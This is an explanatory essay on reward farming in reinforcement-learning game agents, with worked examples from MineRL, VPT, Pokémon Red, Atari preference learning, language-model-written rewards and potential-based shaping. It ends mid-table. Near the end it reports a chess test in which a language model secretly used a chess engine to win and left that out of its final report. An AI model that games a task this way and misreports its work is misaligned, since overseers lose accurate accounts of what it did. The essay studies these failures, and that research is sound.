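The MineRL competitions asked teams to train an agent that starts with nothing in a random Minecraft world and obtains a diamond. The agent first has to collect wood, make a wooden pickaxe, mine stone, make better tools and smelt iron. *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a reward that the agent gets only the first time it completes each step in an episode. The first step is worth 1, each later step is worth twice as much as the one before, and the diamond is worth four times as much as the step before it. *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions* (2021) describes the same rule for the following competition.

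MineRL also provided a "dense" version of the task, which rewards the agent every time it obtains a listed item, according to an answer in lugi7's competition forum thread, *The difference between ObtainDiamondVectorObf and ObtainDiamondDenseVectorObf*.

The dense version gives an agent more to learn from but also makes farming possible. Suppose a block of cobblestone is worth 16 and a diamond 1,024, which fits the doubling rule. In the dense version, 64 blocks of cobblestone earn as much as a diamond. An agent with a pickaxe can dig up 64 blocks quickly and safely, while getting a diamond requires iron tools and a long search underground. If the program also rewards the agent for putting a block down and digging it up again, the agent might not need new stone. In the once-only version, the agent earns 16 for its first block of cobblestone and nothing for later ones.

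For a time, the once-only version didn't work as described. In the forum thread *It seems the server is using ObtainDiamondDense env for evaluation*, users reported that it gave repeated rewards, and a reply confirmed that it shouldn't. The organisers later found several submissions with scores that should have been impossible. In their post *Announcement*, they blamed "an easily exploitable reward loop" in older versions of the software, which was probably the same bug. They allowed each team five extra submissions, said they would rerun top entries that had used the old software, and told teams to retrain their agents. Retraining was necessary because an agent trained with the loop would have learned to use it.

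### Rewarding as many as the agent needs

*SEIHAI* (2021), which describes an agent built for the competition, points out a weakness of the once-only rule. The agent gets no reward for further copies of an item, although it needs several copies of the basic items to craft its tools. For example, a stone pickaxe and a furnace together require 11 blocks of cobblestone, so the agent gets no reward for 10 of them.

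In *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks for Video Games*, Kanervisto, Scheller and colleagues (2021) compromised by rewarding their agent each time it obtained an item it needed, until it had the required number. The agent got frequent rewards while it still needed the item, but gained nothing by farming it afterwards.

They tested it only together with another change, training a separate agent for each item. The average score rose from 3.8 to 4.5, which could be chance given how much the five training runs varied. The best single episode improved from 35 to 99, equivalent to getting two steps further. When they also replaced the learned crafting with fixed sequences of actions, the average rose to 33.5. Carrying out the crafting steps therefore seems to have been a bigger obstacle in this task than the way the program counted items.

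### Item limits in VPT

In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker and colleagues (2022) limited the reward agents could get from each type of item as they worked toward a harder goal, making a diamond pickaxe within 10 minutes. The agents played with a mouse and keyboard, as people do. The researchers first trained a network to imitate players in about 70,000 hours of online videos, then improved it with reinforcement learning.

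They set the limits by working backwards from the diamond pickaxe and adding up what a player would need at each stage. They also included coal, torches and a few spare logs. The last column of the table gives each reward multiplied by its limit.

| Item | Number rewarded | Reward for each | Maximum total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 8 | 1/8 | 1 |
| Planks | 20 | 1/20 | 1 |
| Stick | 16 | 1/16 | 1 |
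| Crafting table | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cobblestone | 11 | 1/11 | 1 |
| Stone pickaxe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Furnace | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coal | 5 | 2/5 | 2 |
| Torch | 16 | 1/8 | 2 |
| Iron ore | 3 | 4/3 | 4 |
| Iron ingot | 3 | 4/3 | 4 |
| Iron pickaxe | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Diamond | no limit | 8/3 | – |
| Diamond pickaxe | no limit | 8 | – |

Baker and colleagues divided the reward for each bulk item by the number they expected the agent to need. They say an agent might otherwise concentrate on making planks and neglect the crafting table, because it could collect the plank reward 20 times but the table reward only once.

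Smaller rewards would not have been enough without the limits. A log earns 1/8, and the four planks it makes earn another 4/20, for a total of 0.325. An agent that cut down and processed a log every six seconds (an invented pace) would earn 32.5 from 100 logs in 10 minutes. Everything in the table before the first diamond adds up to 24, so an agent could earn more by just cutting logs and making planks. With the limits, those 100 logs and their planks earn 2.

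The researchers set no limit on rewards for diamonds and diamond pickaxes so that the agent would keep working after its first success. This seems reasonable, because they wanted more diamonds and each one takes a long search. But it's safe only if the agent can't earn the reward again by dropping a diamond and picking it up.

The best agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, found a diamond in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. People given the same goal managed 57%, 15% and 12%. The videos probably explain most of the agent's success, since an agent trained from scratch on the same reward got almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably.

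Limits also can't correct a reward that leads the agent to do things in an awkward order. Baker and colleagues describe an agent that has just made a wooden pickaxe. The fastest way to earn the cobblestone reward is to dig straight down and leave the crafting table behind. But the agent needs a table again to make the stone pickaxe, so spending a few seconds to pick up the table first is better in the long run.

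### Items that appeared without being crafted

The agents also found a way to get credit for items without crafting them. Dharna and colleagues report that if a player clicks on an item in Minecraft's recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item appears in the inventory. The player uses up no materials and can't use the item. The game doesn't record a crafting event, but the reward program checked the inventory and counted the item as obtained.

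An agent learned to collect the reward for a crafting table this way. It then had no real table, so it couldn't make a wooden pickaxe or anything that depends on one.

The limit reduced how much reward this trick could earn. Under the published reward table, a fake crafting table earns 1 point and further fakes earn nothing. Including the points for logs, planks and sticks, an agent can earn 4 without a working table. It might fake a few tools as well, but it can't mine anything with them. A real table gives it access to most of the remaining 20 points and to the diamonds. Faking the table was therefore a poor strategy even under the flawed reward, and the agent seems to have kept doing it because it hadn't learned to craft properly.

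Results from a better-prepared agent support this. The trick did not appear when the researchers started from a version of the network with extra training on videos of the first few minutes of play, in which people repeatedly make tables and simple tools. Dharna and colleagues suggest that an agent that already knows how to use a real table would abandon the trick even if it rediscovered it, because the trick would leave it with a lower total reward. Greater skill helped the agent avoid the exploit here, whereas in NetHack a more capable agent found the hallucinated Oracle.

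It is less clear how much damage the trick did. According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers thought it was the main reason agents without the extra training failed to learn even the steps needed to make a pickaxe. But in Baker and colleagues' published results, such an agent learned every step up to mining iron ore and making furnaces, which requires real pickaxes. They blame its failure to go further on how rarely the original network smelted iron. The trick may have ruined only some runs.

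A designer could close the loophole by rewarding crafting events instead of inventory contents, at least for items that players have to craft. The per-item limits would still be necessary, since an agent could otherwise keep making sticks to collect more reward.

### Levels in Pokémon Red

Pokémon Red is a 1996 Game Boy game in which the player travels between towns with a team of up to six creatures, called Pokémon, that fight other Pokémon. Defeating a Pokémon gives experience points to every team member that took part and is still conscious. With enough points, a Pokémon rises a level, which makes it stronger and sometimes teaches it a new move. The route has a limited number of battles against other trainers, but wild Pokémon keep appearing in grass and caves. A player can therefore gain levels by staying in one patch of grass and fighting repeatedly, which players call grinding.

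As in NetHack, some of this is good preparation. A team that is too weak will lose to the gym leaders, powerful trainers who guard each stage of the game. So a designer may want to reward the first levels more than later ones.

Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025), in *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, did this with the formula

level reward = 0.5 × min( L, 22 + (L − 22)/4 ),

where L is the sum of the levels of all the Pokémon in the team. Up to a total of 22, each level is worth 0.5. Above 22, each is worth 0.125. They chose 22 as a reasonable level for fighting Misty, the second gym leader. Going from 6 to 22 earns 8, but going from 22 to 38 earns only 2, the same as winning a single important battle against a trainer.

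The formula reduces the reward for grinding but does not eliminate it. It also uses the team's total level, so one Pokémon at level 22 counts the same toward the threshold as two at level 11, although a player with the level 22 Pokémon is much better prepared for Misty. Catching a new Pokémon also raises the total.

The agents trained with PPO at γ = 0.997 on roughly the first fifth of the game. Besides the level reward, they earned 2 for each event (an important battle or a step in the story), 0.005 for each new position they reached on the map, and a reward for healing. The table compares agents trained with and without the level reward, averaged over five runs, to 30 games by skilled human players.

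| Player | Events completed | Highest level in the team | Team size | Reaches Cerulean City | Beats Misty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With level reward | 51.8 | 27.5 | 3.5 | 85% | 27% |
| Without level reward | 57.7 | 27.5 | 1.6 | 79% | 31% |
| Humans | 50.5 | 26.2 | 2.1 | 100% | 100% |

Removing the level reward did not change the strongest Pokémon's level. Pleines and colleagues suggest that agents without it could concentrate on events, most of which are trainer battles that give plenty of experience anyway. The clearest difference is in team size, so the level reward seems mainly to have encouraged the agents to catch more Pokémon.

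This suggests that the agents didn't need a separate reward for levels, at least in the early game, much as OpenAI's Dota 2 agents didn't need a full extra reward for kills. It doesn't show whether reducing the reward above 22 prevented grinding, because the experiments didn't include agents trained with the full 0.5 for every level.

Rewarding the total level can also discourage an agent from visiting useful places. A player can store Pokémon in a computer at a Pokémon Center, the building where teams heal. If the program takes back reward whenever the total falls, an agent that stores a Pokémon by accident loses a lot of reward at once and may learn to avoid the building. A chapter of Whidden's video *Training AI to Play Pokemon with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls this kind of problem "PC Trauma". If the program instead ignores losses and rewards every increase, an agent can farm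 the computer by repeatedly storing and withdrawing the same Pokémon. Rewarding the agent only when the total reaches a new high for the episode avoids both problems.

### Watching the water and flowers

Whidden's early agents had a reward for exploring. As he described it to Dharna and colleagues, the program stored small copies of the screens the agent had seen and compared the current screen with them at each step. If no stored screen was similar enough, the agent got a reward and the program added the new screen.

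The agent can also earn this reward only once for each screen. The reward worked at first, and the agent quickly left its starting room. Then it got stuck in one part of the first town, where it could see moving water, flowers and people walking around. Their movements kept producing screens that counted as new, so the agent could earn reward more easily by watching them than by travelling to the next town.

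If a few objects on the screen move, an agent can keep collecting a once-per-screen reward for a very long time. Suppose ten objects each have four possible positions or stages of animation. They can combine into 4¹⁰ different screens, or more than a million.

Whidden fixed this by raising the threshold, so that a screen had to differ more from the stored ones to count as new. The animations no longer counted, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map. But too high a threshold could exclude a new place that looks much like an old one, such as another stretch of the same cave.

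Pleines, Whidden and colleagues rewarded new map coordinates instead of new screens, so an agent that stands still and watches the flowers earns nothing. The number of coordinates is also limited, but large enough that the size of the reward still matters. When they made the reward ten times larger, the agents did almost nothing but explore, avoiding battles and menus to save time. Only 4% beat Brock, the first gym leader, compared with 99% at the normal setting. When they removed the reward, the agents barely left their starting point and reached none of the milestones.

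### Healing the same Pokémon again and again

The rewards for events, coordinates and levels are limited within an episode, at least in practice. Only the healing reward had no such limit, and it was the one the agents farmed.

In Pokémon Red, the agent received 2.5 times the fraction of health that each Pokémon regained, and lost nothing when a Pokémon got hurt. Healing one Pokémon from nearly zero to full earned almost 2.5, more than the reward for an event. The agent could therefore gain reward repeatedly as its Pokémon got hurt and healed again. Crafter also rewards healing, but it subtracts the same amount for damage.

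The worst case came from agents that started with Bulbasaur, a Pokémon that can drain its opponent's health to heal itself. These agents fought wild Zubats, which can do the same, in a cave called Mt. Moon. Because both Pokémon kept healing, a battle could go on almost indefinitely. Before Bulbasaur fainted, the agent took it to a Pokémon Center and collected the reward for healing it there. In some runs with other settings, agents stayed near their home town, fought wild Pokémon and had the player's mother heal the team.

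The next table shows what happened when the researchers removed the healing reward.

| Starting Pokémon | Healing reward | Heals per episode | Beats Brock | Reaches Cerulean City |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squirtle | yes | 12.8 | 99% | 85% |
| Squirtle | no | 1.5 | 99% | 91% |
| Charmander | yes | 25.9 | 69% | 53% |
| Charmander | no | 2.7 | 94% | 88% |
| Bulbasaur | yes | 399.3 | 95% | 0% |
| Bulbasaur | no | 8.7 | 97% | 26% |

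With Bulbasaur, farming stopped every agent from reaching the next city, on the far side of Mt. Moon. Discounting helps explain why they stayed. At γ = 0.997, a reward 1,000 steps away keeps only 5% of its value, while the next heal is never far off.

Without the reward, the agents almost stopped visiting Pokémon Centers. A team that faints returns to the last Center it visited, or to the player's home if it hasn't visited any, so the agents had to walk much of the route again after each defeat. With Squirtle, they took about 3,500 more steps to reach Cerulean City, and the share that went on to beat Misty fell from 27% to 7%.

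The program could have kept some of the benefit by subtracting reward for damage, as Crafter does, or by rewarding the first visit to each Pokémon Center, which would have encouraged the agent to move its return point forward. Pleines and colleagues didn't test either. They caution that each further refinement of the reward risks introducing new exploits.

Agents in Pokémon Red can also repeat actions that earn no reward, and a limit on rewards would do little to prevent this. Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026) report in *PokeRL* that training often ends in loops of actions, repeated opening of menus or aimless wandering. They added several layers of protection against loops and repeated button presses, and focused on short early tasks such as leaving the house and winning the first battle against the player's rival.

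### Limits on human players

Game publishers have also limited rewards to stop people from farming. Battlefield 2042 (2021) and Battlefield 6 (2025), two shooters published by Electronic Arts, let players design their own matches and fill them with computer-controlled soldiers, or bots. Some players set up matches in which they could kill bots with little resistance, and farmed them for the experience points that unlock weapons and equipment. In both games, the publisher responded by restricting the experience that players could earn from such matches. This made farming less worthwhile, but people who simply preferred to play against bots also unlocked equipment more slowly than those who played ordinary matches. An agent in Crafter, by contrast, loses nothing it needs when a second zombie earns no reward.

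## Rewards learned from people or written by language models

A per-item limit works only if the designer knows in advance which items matter and how many the agent needs. With two newer methods, the designer doesn't have to write the reward by hand. People can judge the agent's play while a network learns to predict their judgements, or a language model can write the reward as code. Agents have farmed both kinds of reward, and both methods have worked best when someone kept watching the trained agents and correcting the reward.

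### Learning a reward from comparisons

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine Atari games with the score blacked out. An annotator received pairs of clips of the agent's play, each 25 steps (about 1.7 seconds) long, and chose the better clip, called them equal, or declined to compare them. A neural network, the reward model, learned to assign each screen a reward that fit these choices. The reward model used the formula that Motif later applied to pairs of NetHack messages, with the rewards added up over each clip.

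The agent trained on the reward model's output for 100,000 steps, the annotator then compared clips of the agent's latest play, and the reward model learned from the new comparisons. This cycle repeated 500 times.

The researchers also had recordings of an expert game tester, which the agent began by imitating. In some runs, the program automatically labelled clips of the expert as better than clips of the agent's early play. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents without recordings made no progress, which left the annotator with nothing useful to compare.

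In most of these experiments the annotator was a program that preferred whichever clip earned more points in the game. The largest runs used 6,800 comparisons, which would take a person about nine hours. Agents trained with these labels and the recordings beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. The next table compares their scores with those of similar agents trained directly on the game's score.

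| Game | Trained on the learned reward | Trained on the game's score |
|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 |

The learned reward did better only in Pong and Private Eye. That is still impressive, given that the comparisons covered less than 1% of the agent's play. But the labels came from the game's score, so we can't tell from these results whether human judgement prevents farming. An agent trained this way in Kangaroo would presumably learn to punch monkeys for points.

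Seaquest shows how a learned reward can encourage farming. Ibarz and colleagues joined all the agent's games into one continuous episode, with a small penalty at the end of each game. The agent never learned to surface for air, because the extra time it could spend shooting enemies by staying down outweighed the penalty. The comparisons also failed to capture how many more points the game gives for rescuing a full load of divers than for shooting. Like clipping, comparisons can make a large reward look much like a small one, because an annotator comparing a clip with one worth 10 points gives the same answer whether the first clip is worth 11 points or 100.

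### What human annotators rewarded

Ibarz and colleagues also hired contractors to compare clips. The contractors' labels worked better than synthetic labels only in Beamrider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The contractors made mistakes in 5% to 10% of comparisons, but their attempts to teach the agent were a larger problem.

In Pong and Breakout, the contractors prioritized hitting the ball over scoring points, so the reward model sometimes made it worthwhile for the agent to drop the ball on purpose, because play restarts with an easy hit. The game's own score doesn't reward this kind of farming. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors marked down clips in which the character died, and the agent became passive. They also tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. Ibarz and colleagues found that this created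 "reward pits", where the agent repeated fruitless movements.

### Agents that stop just short of the goal

To test the reward models further, Ibarz and colleagues took one from a successful run in each game, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agent's reward from the model rose while its game score collapsed.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes two of these agents. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent had to climb a ladder to get a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In Private Eye, the agent had to jump up to a window to catch a suspect, but it moved left and right below the window. Ibarz and colleagues published videos of the exploits but didn't describe in their paper what the Hero agent did, so it isn't clear that this agent was farming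 enemies.

The top rung of the ladder brings the agent closer to reward but is not a goal in itself. Marklund and colleagues describe mistaking it for one as confusing reward, which the agent should collect now, with value, the total reward it can expect from a situation onwards. The top rung has high value because the key is close, but it has no reward of its own. If the reward model rewards the agent for being there, the agent can collect that reward at every step, while it can take the key only once.

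Their mathematical example has three states. The agent starts in an ordinary state, where each attempt to move on has a small probability ε of succeeding. Success takes it to a stepping stone, where it receives a reward of −1 for each step it spends there. From there it can move to the goal, which gives a reward of M and sends it back to the ordinary state.

Suppose ε is 0.01 and M is 100. A full trip takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. Suppose the reward model assigns the stepping stone a reward of 5 instead of −1. A full trip then earns 105, or about 1.03 per step, but standing on the stepping stone earns 5 per step. An agent that maximises the learned reward stays there, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible.

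The error doesn't have to be this large. Marklund and colleagues consider a learned reward of the form

(1 − β) × true reward + β × value.

With the same numbers, the agent stops on the stepping stone once β is a little above 0.02. They prove that any fixed degree of confusion, however slight, makes the agent stop there if the goal's reward is large enough and the agent's opportunities to reach it are rare enough. A larger reward at the goal doesn't help, because it also raises the value of the stepping stone, where the agent can stay indefinitely.

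Marklund and colleagues think people's choices cause this confusion between reward and value. A person comparing two moves will usually prefer the one with better prospects, but the standard training method treats the choice as evidence about immediate reward. They prove that if people judge single moves this way, a reward model with unlimited data learns the value of each state, which the agent then receives as reward. If people compare longer clips, the model learns a mixture of reward and value.

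### How far the diagnosis applies

Marklund and colleagues prove the severe failure only for their three-state example, and they say their definition of confusion is probably too strict for real games. The Private Eye agent also sometimes jumped at the suspect and missed, and the reward model apparently rewarded it for almost catching him. Marklund and colleagues treat this as a separate fault.

Their account of human choices probably doesn't explain the Atari cases either, because the frozen reward models seem to have been trained on synthetic labels, which compared points already scored, not future prospects. Ibarz and colleagues took each frozen model from the best of several runs, and they had only one run per game with the contractors' full set of labels.

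A simpler explanation is that a comparison doesn't show which moment in a clip led the annotator to prefer it. Suppose the agent spends 24 steps on the ladder and takes the key on the 25th, and a total reward of 5 for the clip best fits the annotator's choices. The network could assign all 5 to the key or 0.2 to each step, and both would predict the same choice. But with 0.2 per step, an agent that stays on the ladder indefinitely earns a discounted return of about 20 at γ = 0.99. Ibarz and colleagues likewise suggest that agents can exploit rewards whose timing the model has learned imprecisely. Automatic labels that favour the expert's clips could add to the problem, since the expert also climbs the ladder.

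Under either explanation, the learned reward fails the loop check, just as the handwritten reward in Skiing did.

### Why continued feedback helps

To correct the ladder reward, the reward model needs comparisons that include clips of an agent standing on the ladder and getting nothing. Early clips may contain few of these, because the agent hadn't yet learned to stop there. Once the reward teaches it to do so, its latest play provides many such clips. The annotator prefers clips with real progress, and the reward model learns to lower the reward for the ladder. If the reward model was frozen before then, it can't make this correction.

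Ibarz and colleagues report finding persistent reward hacking only with frozen reward models. With continued feedback, the score sometimes fell for a while as the learned reward rose, then recovered. But continued feedback removes an exploit only if the annotator recognises it as one. In Pong, the contractors gave feedback throughout training, and their labels still made it worthwhile to drop the ball.

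Spawn farming is difficult to recognise in a 1.7-second clip, because killing an enemy looks like good play and walking towards the exit looks unremarkable. An annotator who sees one kill at a time could keep preferring the farming indefinitely. The repetition would be obvious in whole episodes, which OpenAI suggested people could judge in CoastRunners.

To save effort, Ibarz and colleagues collected comparisons less often as training went on, ending at about one-eleventh of the initial rate. An agent that discovers a farm late in training would therefore have longer to exploit it before new comparisons could correct the reward.

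### Reward code written by language models

A language model can also write the reward as a program, which a designer can read and check for loops that an agent could farm. *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 survey, describes the usual procedure. The model receives a description of the game, writes a reward function, and revises it after an agent has trained on it. In the Text2Reward system, people watch the trained agent and describe what it did wrong. *PCGRLLM* (2025) applies a similar procedure to agents that build game levels instead of playing them.

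In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to write rewards for MiniGrid, a set of small grid puzzles. In the DoorKey puzzle, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One generated reward gave 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to farm this reward by walking in circles and completed the task in only about 5% of episodes.

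The reason follows from the arithmetic in the opening section. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while an agent walking in circles moves forward for two steps out of every three and turns on the third. At γ = 0.99, which Wang and colleagues used, circling is worth about 1.3, more than reaching the goal even from one step away. The language model made the same mistake as people who reward movement instead of progress.

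Wang and colleagues then let the model revise its reward code up to three times. An agent trained on each reward for 500 episodes, and a program measured its average reward and success rate. High reward with few successes triggered a warning about reward hacking. The same comparison exposed shield farming in StarCraft II. The model received the measurements and any warnings to guide its revisions. The table shows the average success rate over ten full training runs.

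| Puzzle | No added reward | Written once by the model | Revised by the model | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Revision helped most in DoorKey and KeyCorridor, which have clear intermediate steps such as picking up a key. In LavaGap and FourRooms, agents did best with no added reward.

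It is less clear that the warnings caused the improvement. The revisions used different instructions from the first attempt, and only the revisions came with a list of common mistakes to avoid. When Wang and colleagues kept the list and the measurements but removed the warnings, agents still reached 87.6% in DoorKey and 70.7% in KeyCorridor. They also compared single attempts with revised ones under matching instructions, using three language models on both puzzles. None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

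The warnings can also be wrong. In a smaller test with three runs per puzzle, removing the reward-hacking warning raised success in KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%. The check can't distinguish an agent that is farming from one that has begun to collect useful intermediate rewards but can't yet finish. A designer would need to watch the agent or train it for longer to tell them apart.

### Racing games

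In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tried the method in the commercial game Gran Turismo 7. They asked for an agent that would "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". In each of four rounds, GPT-4o wrote several rewards, and the researchers trained an agent on each. GPT-4.1, which can process images, compared the agents using video and driving data. One researcher then watched the best agent and wrote comments for the next round.

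Some agents gained an advantage by taking illegal shortcuts, so the researchers disqualified any agent that spent more time off the track, or in contact with other cars, than GT Sophy, Sony's superhuman racing agent, did in test runs. The table shows how many of ten final agents avoided disqualification, and how many had a better average finishing position than GT Sophy.

| Method | Within the limits | Better than GT Sophy |
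|---|---|---|
| Several rewards per round, human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward per round, human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Several rewards per round, no human comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

A few written comments made a large difference. With both video and driving data, the vision model's preferences matched people's 74% of the time, nearly as often as people agreed with each other (79%). It could therefore choose the better of two agents fairly well, but that doesn't mean it could tell whether the better one was driving acceptably. With video alone, its agreement with people fell to 63%.

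The failures probably came more from the sizes of the rewards than from missing rules. All 200 reward functions from the most successful method penalised collisions and leaving the track. An agent will still take a shortcut if it gains more reward than it loses to the penalty for leaving the track. Ma and colleagues adjusted the weights of two poor rewards to match their best one almost perfectly, then retrained the agents. In one case, the new agent finished higher but collided more.

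In *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games*, Afonso, Leite and colleagues (2025) used a language model only to set the weights of four rewards that people had written for a simpler racing game. The rewards covered speed, leaving the road, position across the road and following a set path. OpenAI's o3 chose the weights, then revised them using statistics on the trained agent. The share of test runs in which the agent finished a lap rose from 12.4% to 73.6% after one revision and to 80.4% after five.

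A human expert working from the same statistics reached 93.6% on the fourth revision, then made a change that cut it to 26.0%. With the expert's first weights, no agent finished a lap, and 94% of runs timed out. A car that collects the path-following reward without going anywhere would produce those figures, much like the skier who stood between the flags. But Afonso and colleagues don't describe how the cars drove, so this is only a possibility.

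People still did much of the work in all three projects. They defined success, chose which facts about the game the reward could use, and set the limits that separated good play from bad. Wang and colleagues' automatic warning, for instance, works only because a program can tell whether the agent reached the goal. In a game where nobody can write that test, a person has to watch the agent play. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier systems for often needing human feedback or an extensive search.

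### Telling the agent what is meant

If an agent can read, its designer can also state the intended goal in words. An instruction to finish the race is useful to a language model but not to an Atari agent trained on images.

*Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) describes a chess experiment with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The instructions, taken from an earlier experiment by Dean Valentine, told Astra that the test measured "your ability to play chess" against top chess programs, and that only a win would score. Stockfish, a very strong chess engine, was available on the same computer. Astra used it in all 20 runs, winning 19 games and drawing the other, and never mentioned the engine in its final report.

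Hoang then linked the words "your own ability" to a short definition requiring the judgements and decisions to come from Astra's own thinking. The definition didn't mention engines or forbid any tool. Astra read it at the start of all five runs, never used the engine, and lost every game.

Hoang next looked for the shortest effective wording, testing 41 versions three times each and then the best five in ten new runs each. Replacing "your ability" with "your own reasoning" reduced engine use to 1 run in 10. None of the runs with three short definitions based on "reasoning" used the engine, while 3 in 10 did with a definition based on "knowledge".

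These samples are small. If Astra still used the engine 45% of the time, five runs in a row without it would happen about once in twenty attempts. Even so, the difference from 20 out of 20 is too large to attribute to chance. The comparison covers only one game, though, and Hoang tested no model other than Astra.

Hoang argues that Astra may have misunderstood an ambiguous task rather than knowingly broken a rule, since OpenAI trains it to use tools. This is a reasonable reading of the first result, but it doesn't explain why Astra left the engine out of its report. Brendan Long, a reader of Hoang's post, objects that a designer needs to know in advance that the agent will do what the designer intended. Hoang could try dozens of wordings because the exploit was already known, but a designer facing a new game wouldn't know which word to define.

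Astra was not trained in this experiment, and the point for a win appeared only in its instructions. In the text version of the boat race, an instruction to complete laps improved a model that was not trained on the task, while training on the visible reward taught other models to go back and forth. If a designer trained Astra on the chess task and rewarded only wins, runs with the engine would earn 1 and almost all honest runs would earn 0. Training would reinforce using the engine, regardless of the instructions, unless the designer removed the engine or withheld the reward for games won with it.

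## How to redesign a kill reward and test the result

A designer who finds an agent farming kills can change the size of the kill reward, how often the agent receives it, or what happens to it when the enemy respawns. Several of these changes stop the farming in the level where the designer tries them, but some fail when the map, the respawn rate or the discount factor changes. We can compare them by calculation in the simple level from the opening section, where an enemy respawns every 100 steps and an exit 200 steps away gives a reward of 10.

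### Potential-based shaping

Ng and colleagues proved a theorem about extra rewards that guide an agent through a game. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might rise as the agent nears the exit. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The theorem says that the best policy with this extra reward is also the best policy without it.

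The proof is short. If an episode passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) from the first step cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the same happens at every later step. After T steps, only two terms remain:

γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(s₀).

The first term shrinks to zero if the agent plays forever and the potentials stay within some limit. It is also zero if the episode ends in a state to which the designer gave a potential of zero. In both cases, the total is −Φ(s₀), which the agent's choices cannot affect. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so the theorem of Ng and colleagues applies to nearly optimal policies as well as the best one.

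This is why an agent gains no advantage from a loop. A loop adds exactly zero extra reward without discounting, but it can add a positive amount with discounting, which may alarm a designer checking for farms. Suppose Φ is minus the number of steps to the exit, and the agent stands still 200 steps away. At γ = 0.99, it receives 0.99 × (−200) + 200 = 2 on every step. Over unlimited time, the discounted total is 200. But an agent that walks to the exit also collects 200 in extra reward, plus the reward for reaching it.

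### When the guarantee fails

The γ in the formula has to match the one used in training. If a program leaves it out and gives a reward of Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the agent can benefit from delaying losses. An agent that gains 1 and loses it 100 steps later keeps about 10% of the gain at γ = 0.999 and 63% at γ = 0.99, because the later loss is discounted. Clipping can also break the guarantee, as in the earlier trapdoor example. Without discounting, the theorem applies only to games that are certain to end.

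The potential at the end of an episode is easy to overlook. Grzes (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, analyses shaping in games that end. Suppose a designer replaces the kill reward with a potential equal to the number of kills so far. Each kill then earns about 1, and an agent that leaves after five kills should lose 5 at the exit, where the potential drops to zero. If the program omits this deduction, an agent that makes m kills and then leaves has a return of

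(10 + m) × γ^(100m + 200).

At γ = 0.999, leaving at once is worth 8.19 and leaving after one kill is worth 8.15, so the agent should still leave at once despite the mistake. At γ = 0.9999, the agent's best choice is to make about 90 kills before leaving, which delays its exit by 9,000 steps.

A correct potential preserves the best policy of the reward the designer adds it to, even if that policy is to farm. If the designer keeps the 1 point per kill and adds a potential for progress towards the exit, farming is still the best policy at γ = 0.999. The potential may help the agent find the exit sooner, but with enough training the agent should go back to the spawn point.

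To stop the farming, the designer has to move the kill reward from the game's basic reward into the potential. For example, Φ could be 1 from the moment the agent kills the enemy until the enemy respawns, and 0 otherwise. A kill then adds about 1 to the reward and the respawn subtracts it, much like subtracting healed damage in StarCraft II. The agent still gets an immediate signal for a kill, which can help it learn to fight. But kills add nothing to its total, so it should fight only when fighting helps it reach the exit.

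A potential therefore can't make kills valuable for their own sake. A designer who wants the agent to hunt enemies even when they aren't in the way has to include kills in the basic reward and decide which kills should count.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of shaping reward can change the best policy in some game, so a designer who knows nothing about a game's rules or basic reward can't be sure such a reward is safe. But designers usually know a good deal about their game, and a reward that would fail in other games may work well in theirs.

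### Six ways to change the reward

At γ = 0.999, farming earns a higher return than leaving unless the exit reward is above about 11.6 or the kill reward is below about 0.86. A designer could also penalize the agent for every step, limit the number of rewarded kills, reward only the first kill of each enemy, or subtract the kill reward when the enemy respawns. The table shows the agent's best plan under each reward, with its return in brackets.

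| Reward | Best plan at γ = 0.99 | Best plan at γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
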